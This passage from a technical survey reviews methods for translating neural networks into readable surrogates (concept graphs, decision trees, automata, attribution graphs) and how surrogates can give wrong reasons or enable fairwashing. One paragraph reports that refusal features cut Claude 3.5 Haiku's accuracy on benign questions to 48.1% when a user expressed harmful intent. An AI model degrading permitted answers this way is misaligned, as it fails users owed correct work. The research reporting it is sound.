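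Neither test measures fidelity, meaning agreement with the network's output, because the graph does not output a class. A network could detect feet reliably but give them no weight in its decision, and the graph would still contain a stable node for feet. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing fidelity when they kept only the activations matched to the top 10% of patterns and set the rest to zero, but they used the result to reconstruct a picture instead of running the rest of the classifier on it. They describe the graph as a rough representation of the network.

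### Decision modes

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, connect parts to the network's output. They object that earlier trees distilled from networks do not explain anything in terms people would use. Before building their own tree, they modify the network's top convolutional layers and retrain it with a penalty that pushes each top filter to respond to one part in one place. The tree therefore explains the modified network, not the original. The penalty does not work with networks that have skip connections.

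The layers after these filters use ReLUs. As in exact conversion, they reduce to a weighted sum once it is known which units are on:

y ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_D x_D + b.

Here y is the score for the category, x_d is the average strength of filter d, and g_d is the filter's weight for this image. The weights differ between images, so head filters may matter most for a standing bird and wing filters for a flying one.

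The tree starts with one leaf for every training image of the category, containing that image's weights. The algorithm then merges groups of images two at a time, giving each merged group a shared set of weights, called a decision mode, and dropping filters that contribute little. It favors merges that keep the category distinguishable from other images, and it penalizes the number of groups so that merging continues. The finished tree has about five general modes just below the root and hundreds of specific ones further down. People label each filter with a part. A part's contribution to the score is the sum of w_d x_d over its filters, where w_d is the mode's weight for filter d and x_d is the filter's strength.

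The tree is a hierarchy of clusters rather than a series of tests, and it cannot classify images without the network. To place a new image, the method computes the image's weights from the network and picks the mode whose weights point in the most similar direction.

The table shows the results for VGG-16 on 30 animal categories, where the network was right 96.7% of the time. The score error is the average difference between the tree's score and the network's on images of the category, as a share of the highest score. The overlap compares each filter's contribution according to the tree with its contribution according to the image's own weights, and 1 is a perfect match.

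| Level of the tree | Nodes | Accuracy | Score error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 89.0% | 0.064 | 0.30 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.063 | 0.36 |
| 50th | 236.5 | 88.6% | 0.049 | 0.52 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.034 | 0.65 |
| Leaves | one per image | 87.8% | 0 | 1.00 |

The paper does not report an agreement rate, but its accuracies imply that the five general modes agree with the network on between 91.1% and 97.7% of images, and the leaves on between 84.5% and 91.1%. The leaves do worse even though they reproduce the network's scores exactly for images of the right animal. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method uses only images of the animal to find shared reasons. An image of something else has no mode of its own, so it gets weights meant for the animal.

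The general modes match the network's decisions best, but their filter contributions overlap with the network's actual ones by only 0.23. Adding up the filter contributions within each part hides much of this mismatch. On a bird dataset where the overlap was 0.21, the average error in a part's contribution was 1.3% of the average score.

### Switching concepts off

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) argue that an explanation should predict what happens when something changes. Altering single units and recording the effect may not give a useful explanation, because a single unit rarely means anything to a person and altering it can produce a combination of activations that no real image would cause.

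They therefore train autoencoders, small networks that compress a layer's activations into a few maps and then reconstruct them. Each map is treated as a concept. The training penalises three things:

- differences between the original and reconstructed activations;
- changes in the classifier's output when it runs on the reconstructed activations, which count far more;
- maps that are scattered or that overlap in what they represent.

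Harradon and colleagues then run many images through the network while setting each map to zero with a probability of 10%. They reduce each map to its average, sort the averages into two bins, and use the results to fit a Bayesian network, a graph in which each concept's probability depends on the concepts in the layer before. They estimate the probabilities from the data but take the direction of the arrows from the order of the layers.

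The graph makes it possible to estimate a concept's expected causal effect. This is the average change in an output's probability when the concept is forced to each of its values, with each value weighted by how likely it is given what was observed. Suppose a network outputs "pedestrian" for 60% of images, 80% if a concept is forced on and 30% if it is forced off. If the concept is normally on in 60% of images, it is on in 80% of those labelled "pedestrian". For an image labelled "pedestrian", the expected effect is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.6) + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.10.

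In a VGG-16 network trained to detect pedestrians, the strongest concept had an effect of 0.175, though the paper does not say what it represents. A concept that seemed to be a person's outline scored 0.097, and one for feet only 0.0007. These names come from looking at the images with the most similar maps. Intervening on the network's activations and recording the consequences gives better evidence of influence than a tree's tests do. However, the paper doesn't report how often the Bayesian network's predictions match the classifier's, or how much the autoencoders change the classifier's output.

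### Graphs trained to match the network's output

Only the structural concept graphs in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) are trained directly to reproduce the original network's output. The method cuts images of a class into patches, groups the patches by the network's internal features, and keeps the groups that matter most for the class as concepts. For a fire engine, the four main concepts are the grill, the bumper, the wheels and the ladder.

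For each new image, the method builds one graph per class. The nodes are the patches that match the class's concepts, and every pair of nodes is linked. Each link stores the positions of its two patches and a learned weight. A graph neural network, which updates each node using information from its neighbours, takes all the graphs as input and outputs a score for every class. Training minimises the difference between these scores and the teacher's, sometimes with one concept hidden. The method then calculates how much each node and link raised or lowered a class's score.

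Ge and colleagues show examples in which the two models give nearly identical scores, but they report no overall agreement rate. In their main test, which concerns the explanations, they took 119 images that the Xception network had misclassified and replaced the patches the graph identified as harmful with good patches from other images of the correct class.

| Change to the image | Images still misclassified |
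|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Random patches pasted in | 117 |
| Good patches replaced with other good ones | 115 |
| Harmful patches replaced with good ones | 5 |

This is strong evidence that the graphs locate the regions behind these mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the links, because the method attributed 108 of the 119 errors to both the concepts and their arrangement.

An experiment with toy vehicles tested the links better. Ge and colleagues trained a classifier on buses, military vehicles and tanks, each photographed in only one pose. It correctly classified 50% of test images with mixed poses. The graphs suggested that it recognised the parts of military vehicles but not their arrangement. Adding 450 pictures of these vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose had no effect. *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans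 and neural networks* (2024) later used the same kind of graph to show people a network's reasoning about each class.

### What each graph keeps

| Graph | What it copies | Where the names come from | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | Positions of patterns in the inner layers | A few labelled parts | How parts lead to a class |
| Decision modes | Weights of the last layers | People label every filter | Minor filters, and images of other classes |
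| Causal graph | Effects of switching concepts off | People compare similar images | Where a concept appears, and most of its strength |
| Structural concept graph | Class scores | People look at groups of patches | Anything outside the detected patches |

Of the four methods, the structural concept graph is the closest to a surrogate, but a neural network produces its scores, and each node starts with 2,048 numbers. A person reads only a summary of what that network computes. People choose the names in all four methods, so a faithful node can still have a misleading name. For example, a node called "wheel" might respond to any dark circle.

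### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods produce rules instead of graphs. NeSyFOLD, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, turns the filters of a CNN's last convolutional layer into yes-or-no concepts and learns rules with exceptions. One rule classifies an image as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. Because the rules output a class, their fidelity is how often they agree with the CNN. According to the review, the rule sets can often be shrunk by over 60% without losing fidelity.

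*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains one prediction at a time. It ranks the features entering the network's last layer by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds them one by one until the layer predicts that class again. The median number needed was one for ResNet-50 and between three and seven for three other networks. The selected features match the network's prediction 100% of the time, but only because the procedure keeps adding features until they do.

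A more informative figure is that 97.4% to 98.9% of the selected features that had a threshold for counting as active met it on new images. To find the region a feature depends on, Geng and colleagues blur parts of the image until the feature falls below its threshold. Naming the feature is harder. One feature in a ConvNeXt network helped to explain predictions in 534 classes, and may represent different things in each.

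They also tested the explanations on 465 people, who tried to predict a network's output on new images. People did better with VisionLogic than with two older methods in all three tasks, and the differences were significant in two of them. One of the older methods was ACE, which Ge and colleagues used as the basis for extracting concepts. Compared with a baseline group, people who saw ACE's explanations were about 1% more accurate at predicting which images the network would label as huskies or wolves, and 4% less accurate for otters and beavers.

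*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming of concepts. It uses a language model to list the concepts in an image, a second model to find each one, and a third to paint over it. The fall in the classifier's confidence measures how much the concept mattered. The method needs no access to the classifier's weights. A knowledge graph collects the results across thousands of images, so users can query which concepts matter for a class. The graph does not predict classes, so it has no rate of agreement with the classifier.

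In Russo and colleagues' example, removing "parrot" or "plumage" lowered the confidence in "macaw" far more than removing "beak" or "eye". A language model concluded from this that the classifier does not rely mainly on the beak and eyes. But painting over the parrot also removes its beak and eyes, leaving a picture with no bird. The graph also stores how much of the image each concept covers, which would allow a fairer comparison.

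*CFM* (2026) arranges a vision model's concepts in a hierarchy, for instance linking solar panels to electricity. It reports that some groups make visual sense but get automatic names that are too general, possibly because the vocabulary lacks the right word.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adds concepts to images instead of removing them. In one example, adding glasses to images of two people did not change an age classifier's output, but adding grey hair to the man made it classify him as old. The framework also includes a causal model of how these concepts occur together. Making someone older in that model makes both grey hair and glasses more likely, so the result reflects several changes.

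*Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs of vision transformers. The nodes are components of the network, such as attention heads, and the edges show how information flows between them. These graphs resemble the attribution graphs for language models described in the next section.

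## Translating transformers and language models

The language models in wide use today are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token (a word, part of a word or other symbol), whereas a recurrent network passes a single hidden state along the sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds to each vector a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors' contents. To predict the next token, a language model draws on the vectors of all earlier tokens, so the information it stores grows with the length of the text, while a finite automaton has a fixed number of states.

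### Automata from small transformers

Methods that divide up a recurrent network's hidden states need a substitute for those states in a transformer. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network with Weiss and colleagues' version of L*. The recurrent network learned to match both the transformer's answers and the vector from which the transformer computes them. When it learned only the answers, agreement between the transformer and the automaton on Tomita grammar 6, a difficult language, fell from 76% to 51%.

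The main experiments covered 16 languages, each of which a finite automaton can recognise exactly. About half of the sequences in each dataset belonged to the language.

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Recurrent network's agreement with transformer | Automaton's agreement with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight languages, including "no three zeros in a row" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets nested up to two deep | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
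| Tomita grammar 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita grammar 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The correct automata typically have fewer than ten states. Where the transformer had not fully learned the language, the extracted automata had about 30 states, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the transformer had memorised particular sequences. This evidence is weak for the language of numbers divisible by 3, because the extracted automaton disagrees with the transformer on 31% of sequences. L* also adds states to account for isolated errors, as the TAYSIR results suggested, and some of the errors here may come from the recurrent network used between the transformer and the automaton.

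The parity result may mean very little. A transformer that gave almost every sequence the same answer would be right about half the time on this dataset, and a one-state automaton would match the transformer's answers almost perfectly.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) argue that the intermediate network is unnecessary, and that an automaton extracted from it reflects that network's states instead of the transformer's. A transformer that recognises such a language must work out which state the language's automaton would be in, but it does so from the whole sequence at once rather than from the previous state. They therefore apply the method directly to the vector that the transformer's last layer passes to its output.

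They trained three one-layer transformers on each of seven languages, using sequences of 32 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 100. The task was to predict the state of the correct automaton, which had two to four states. The method recovered this exact automaton from 19 of the 21 transformers, each time in 0.3 seconds or less. For the other two, it reached its 30-second limit and returned a large automaton.

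An extracted automaton could be correct for the task without matching the transformer. For parity, the method found the correct two-state automaton in two of three runs, but the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. At the last ten positions of the test sequences, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time. The search for counterexamples had checked short sequences, on which the transformers followed the rule.

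Extraction was more revealing when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on sequences that belong to the language. For the language of sequences made up entirely of ones, the transformers' accuracy at the last ten positions was 0%, while the extracted automata matched the transformers 100% of the time. The automata lacked the state that the correct automaton enters after a zero, from which it can never accept. Their training data contained no zeros, so the transformers had not learned that a single zero makes a sequence permanently invalid.

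### Which languages a transformer can learn

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, prove that transformers that store numbers with fixed precision and receive no information about positions can recognise exactly the languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. These transformers cannot recognise parity, because its automaton keeps switching between "even" and "odd".

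Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with 15 runs per language, and the results fitted the theory. At least one run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages within the limit, but no run did on any of the seven outside it. LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) reached 100% on all twelve.

They also trained transformers to predict the next symbol, and counted a prediction as correct if the language allowed that symbol. On one language outside the limit, called RDP-1, the best transformer was right 98.3% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would predict 100 symbols in a row without a mistake only about 18% of the time. Neither a linear classifier nor a small neural network could reliably tell from the transformer's internal vectors which state the correct automaton was in. For two languages within the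 limit, the transformers made no errors and the linear classifier could separate the states.

The bracket-language results in the other two studies don't necessarily contradict this limit, even though the automata for those languages also return to earlier states. Those transformers did receive information about positions, and Adriaensen and Maene's were less reliable than their scores indicate. For brackets nested up to two deep, accuracy at the last ten positions was 100%, but the first mistake came after about 45 symbols on average.

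Even when an equivalent automaton exists, it can be far too large to write down. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with N but which can count up to 2^(2^N), or about 4.3 billion for N = 5 and 18 billion billion for N = 6. The number of states in an equivalent automaton must grow doubly exponentially with N. Checking whether two transformers recognise the same language can also take doubly exponential time. These are worst cases that the researchers designed, and a trained transformer may have a much smaller automaton.

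### Testing for states without extracting an automaton

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer's predictions are consistent with the states of the correct automaton, using tasks where that automaton is already known. The usual test, whether each predicted token is valid, can be far too easy to pass. In the paper's example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

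Their tests use the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two different states of a smallest automaton, some continuation is valid from only one of them. (L* relies on the same fact when it adds an ending to separate two rows.) Two sequences that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations.

- The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
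- The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that separate them. Recall is the share of the true ones that also separate the sequences according to the model. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct.

A model allows a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above 1%. Compression is a strict test, since a pair of sequences scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one sequence but not the other.

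Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
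|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the third model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist, even though they had designed the reconstruction to favour real streets wherever possible. When they added errors to correct directions at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan, so occasional errors do not explain the incoherence of the model's map.

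The incoherence hurt performance when a trip departed from the model's chosen route. Replacing 1% of turns with random valid ones reduced the first model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The model trained on random routes still completed 74% of trips when 75% of its turns were replaced, even though its map was wrong.

A faithful automaton for any of these models would be very hard to read. The correct automaton already has about 21 million states, one for nearly every combination of current intersection and destination. People can understand it because a map with 4,580 intersections summarises it. An automaton that matched the transformer would need extra states wherever the model treats two routes to the same place differently, and a street map could not summarise these extra states.

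### Attribution graphs

Researchers have mostly tried to trace how a large language model arrives at a particular output, instead of building an automaton for all of its behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this tracing by replacing part of the model with units that are easier to interpret.

Each layer of a transformer contains attention and an ordinary feedforward network, called an MLP. The team at Anthropic trained a large set of new units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. A feature reads the vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

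aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l.

Here xˡ is the vector at layer l, aˡ holds the features' activations, and ŷˡ is the imitation of the MLP's output. W_enc and W_dec are learned weights, with a separate W_dec for each pair of layers. JumpReLU outputs 0 unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the squared error of the imitation plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

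The largest set for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Replacing the original model's MLPs with features produces the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

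To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, and fix the attention weights at the values the original model used. These changes guarantee that the adjusted model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

The attribution graph shows how the adjusted model computes its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target. For example, a source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. A feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of the edges leading to it.

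In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting their first letters, and from there to "DAG". The researchers named the features and grouped similar ones by hand.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the team prunes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The table shows how much they could remove from the graph for another acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens that remain in the graph, rather than from error terms and pruned nodes.

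| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

For a graph of a different prompt, which the team presents as representative, completeness was 0.80. A stricter measure, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens, was 0.61, which leaves the source of the other 39% unexplained.

The team also switched off features in the original model to check the graphs' predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they changed the activations in both the original and the adjusted model, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more in later layers.

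Some graphs miss the important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that it answered "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The model had used attention to select the right option, and the method does not explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. In the graph for a malware request written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms.

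Attribution graphs differ from model translation in two ways. The replacement model keeps all the original's attention layers and has millions of features, so it is not usefully smaller than the original. The readable part, the pruned graph, covers one output for one prompt, so it is closer to a LIME explanation than to a decision tree for a whole dataset.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across prompts, but most were hard to interpret, partly because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. They had more success with addition of numbers below 100, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. This is closer to a translation, but it covers only a narrow task and still involved 2,931 features in the 18-layer model.

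### Later work and the change of direction

Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI, soon replicated and extended this work, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe. Some progress since then concerns attention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an experiment with 129 two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when the user expressed harmful intent. The researchers found that features for detecting harm and for refusing reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This explains one behaviour across a set of questions, and the intervention confirms the explanation in the original model.

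Other researchers question whether a replacement model is necessary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that the MLPs' own units, called neurons, are active on few inputs, have short descriptions and behave predictably. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the best-known evidence for hopelessly tangled neurons came from the flaws of one early image network. With ordinary improvements to its design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If this holds generally, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, it would contradict Frosst and Hinton's advice to stop examining individual units and remove the gap between a replacement model and the original.

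In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. But even with a readable description of every neuron, a reader would have to combine millions of descriptions to explain the model.

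The two best-known teams in this field have meanwhile moved away from seeking such an account. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but this has proved difficult. It now prioritizes work that can improve safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why models misbehave and monitoring their internal activity. This work has become more urgent because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

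Lindsey reports more success with tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production. The text describes what the model is processing but does not predict its output, so an agreement rate cannot measure how faithful the text is. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

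## When a close imitation gives the wrong reasons

A surrogate tree can match a bank's network on every applicant and still give the wrong reason for a rejection, because fidelity compares only outputs. If the tree rejects an applicant because of a low income, the network may have rejected the same applicant for a different reason.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate can match its teacher perfectly and still give the wrong reasons. In their example, the feature x₁ follows a standard normal distribution, and x₂ always equals x₁. The teacher outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0. Fidelity is 100%, but the surrogate's only test uses a feature that the teacher ignores. More data from the same distribution would never reveal the mismatch. If the two features became independent, the models would agree only half the time.

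The correlation does not have to be perfect. If x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the two models agree with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which is 95.5% for a correlation of 0.99 and 85.6% for 0.9. Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a more general bound. Suppose the best readable surrogate disagrees with the teacher on 1% of inputs, and the best model of any kind that does not use race disagrees with it on 2%. If making that second model readable without using race adds another 1% disagreement, some readable surrogate that does not use race disagrees with the teacher on at most 1% + 2 × 2% + 1% = 6% of inputs. A surrogate can match the teacher this closely without using race because other features, such as a postcode, often carry much of the same information.

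A surrogate can also rely on a feature that the teacher does not use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. A linear model cannot fit a curved effect of age, and it could use race to make up part of the difference because race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data. Even if COMPAS does not use race, its scores could still differ greatly between racial groups.

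### A power-grid controller and its tree

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) compared the features that a teacher and its surrogates relied on. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 256 units that controlled a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. When a line is close to its limit, the controller can switch equipment from one busbar (a shared connection point in a substation) to another, which sends power along different lines. The controller has 219 possible actions.

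The researchers ran the teacher and kept the states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different labels. They fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 trees. In the final test, each controller ran the grid for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

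| Controller | Agreement with teacher's top action | Agreement within top three | Episodes completed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | 3 | 1,822 |
| Teacher | – | – | 37 | 4,530 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 59 | 5,584 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 59 | 5,581 |

Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each controller depended on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the states, a method called permutation importance. The teacher relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree and the forest relied mainly on bus topology, meaning which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. An engineer would therefore be wrong to conclude from reading the tree that the teacher also relied mainly on bus topology.

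The mismatch may arise because the switch positions in the training data partly result from the teacher's earlier actions, so they could predict its next action even if the teacher depends little on them. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree may do badly when familiar switch positions occur with different power flows. They also advise caution with permutation importance when features are correlated, so the true difference between the controllers may be smaller or larger than it appears.

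The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because two actions dominate the teacher's choices. According to the paper, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives action 147, which rearranges a single substation. The drawing shows only the top three levels of a tree with depth 18, so there may be further tests below this "leaf". The teacher chose action 147 about 2,700 times and action 67 about 1,540 times, so action 147 can account for at most 64% of the teacher's choices. More than a quarter of the samples at that leaf must therefore have a different label. A useful baseline would be how often always choosing action 147 matches the teacher, but the paper does not report this.

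Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree outperformed the teacher partly because the teacher was not fully trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action in the same state. Making the teacher always take its most probable action would test this. Although the tree pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one episode, its better results are a reason to consider using it as the controller, but not evidence that it explains the teacher.

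### A different tree from each extraction

If the tests in an extracted tree were the teacher's reasons, repeating the extraction should give the same tests. Zhou and colleagues checked this on eight real datasets. For each dataset, they extracted 100 trees from the same random forest. An ordinary method, which generates one set of inputs at the start, produced between 70 and 100 different trees per dataset, and on five datasets no two trees were the same.

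Zhou and colleagues' own method, which generates up to 500,000 inputs for each split, produced between 4 and 41 different trees. The most common tree appeared in 13 to 86 of 100 runs. As in their test on artificial data, the difference did not show up in fidelity. They counted two trees as different if any feature or threshold differed, so some of the differences may be minor.

One of the forests diagnosed severe depression from 88 questions. The ordinary method gave 100 different trees, while the stabilised method gave the same tree 86 times. That tree uses at most five questions per patient and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. If a clinic uses the tree for screening, the tree's tests are the real reasons for the results, even if chance helped to select them. But Zhou and colleagues argue that the tests must at least be reproducible if they are to explain how the forest makes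 a diagnosis.

However, a reproducible result can still give the wrong reasons. In the example with two identical features, an algorithm that breaks ties by choosing the first column would produce the same wrong tree every time. Kolen raised a similar objection to extracted automata, since the automaton can depend on how the observer divides the hidden states.

### Fairwashing

When many surrogates have similar fidelity, a company can choose the one that makes its model look best. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

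A surrogate can agree with a network on almost every decision and still hide much of its unfairness. Suppose a bank's network approves 30% of men and 20% of women, and a third of the applicants are women. A surrogate that makes the same decisions, except that it approves 25% of women by accepting some the network rejected, halves the gap between the groups. It differs from the network on only 1.7% of applicants, so its fidelity is 98.3%.

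Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search for such surrogates. Their program, LaundryML, produces many short lists of if-then rules and looks for low values of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and a larger β gives it more weight. The teachers were random forests. On census data about income, the program found a rule list with an unfairness of 0.058, compared with the forest's 0.13, and a fidelity of 90.8%. On data about reoffending, the rule list lowered unfairness from the forest's 0.17 to 0.080, but its fidelity was only 74.8%.

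Part of this reduction may occur without any intent to deceive. A surrogate that gives everyone the same answer has no unfairness by this measure, so a surrogate can look fairer than its teacher simply because it is cruder.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, extended the test to four datasets and to other teachers, including neural networks. They fitted logistic regressions with less than half the teacher's unfairness. Fidelity was above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit-card default. The credit-card result is the least worrying, because those teachers' own unfairness was only about 0.03.

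Fidelity stayed about as high for people whose data was not used to build the surrogates. The surrogates often matched other models too. One matched a neural network on 95% of cases and three other types of model on 93% to 95%. An auditor therefore cannot rely on fidelity dropping when a misleading surrogate is tested on new people or when the company updates its model.

Reporting fidelity separately for each group would help. The surrogate's unfairness can differ from the network's by no more than the sum of their disagreement rates in the two groups. In the bank example, the surrogate disagrees with the network on 5% of women and no men, so only decisions about women changed. Aïvodji and colleagues propose computing the whole range of unfairness among surrogates with a given fidelity. A wide range means that the company had a lot of freedom to choose its surrogate. An auditor who can run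 the network can measure its unfairness directly, without a surrogate.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading surrogates affect people's trust. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored whether defendants had previously been jailed or missed a court date. Most of the 47 law students they surveyed considered race and gender unacceptable and the other two features relevant. The model was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and surrogates to others. They asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

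| What participants saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail and court history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only jail and court history | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, but the differences were very large. The researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. In a separate test, six of the students could explore several surrogates, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

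A company can also mislead without building a false surrogate. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to that group, or if their income were twice as high. Both statements may be true, but the bank can hide its discrimination by giving only the second.

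### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin concludes that people should use models that are readable from the start for high-stakes decisions, rather than explain black-box models. If a surrogate agrees with a network 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person affected cannot tell which. A completely faithful surrogate would make the network unnecessary. Using a surrogate also means checking two models for mistakes instead of one.

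The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin holds that they usually are when the data consist of meaningful features, and compares COMPAS with a model of three rules. It predicts an arrest if a person is

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The two models had similar error rates on data from one county in Florida, although COMPAS uses over 130 factors. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing mistakes. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of a typing mistake, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one.

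Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

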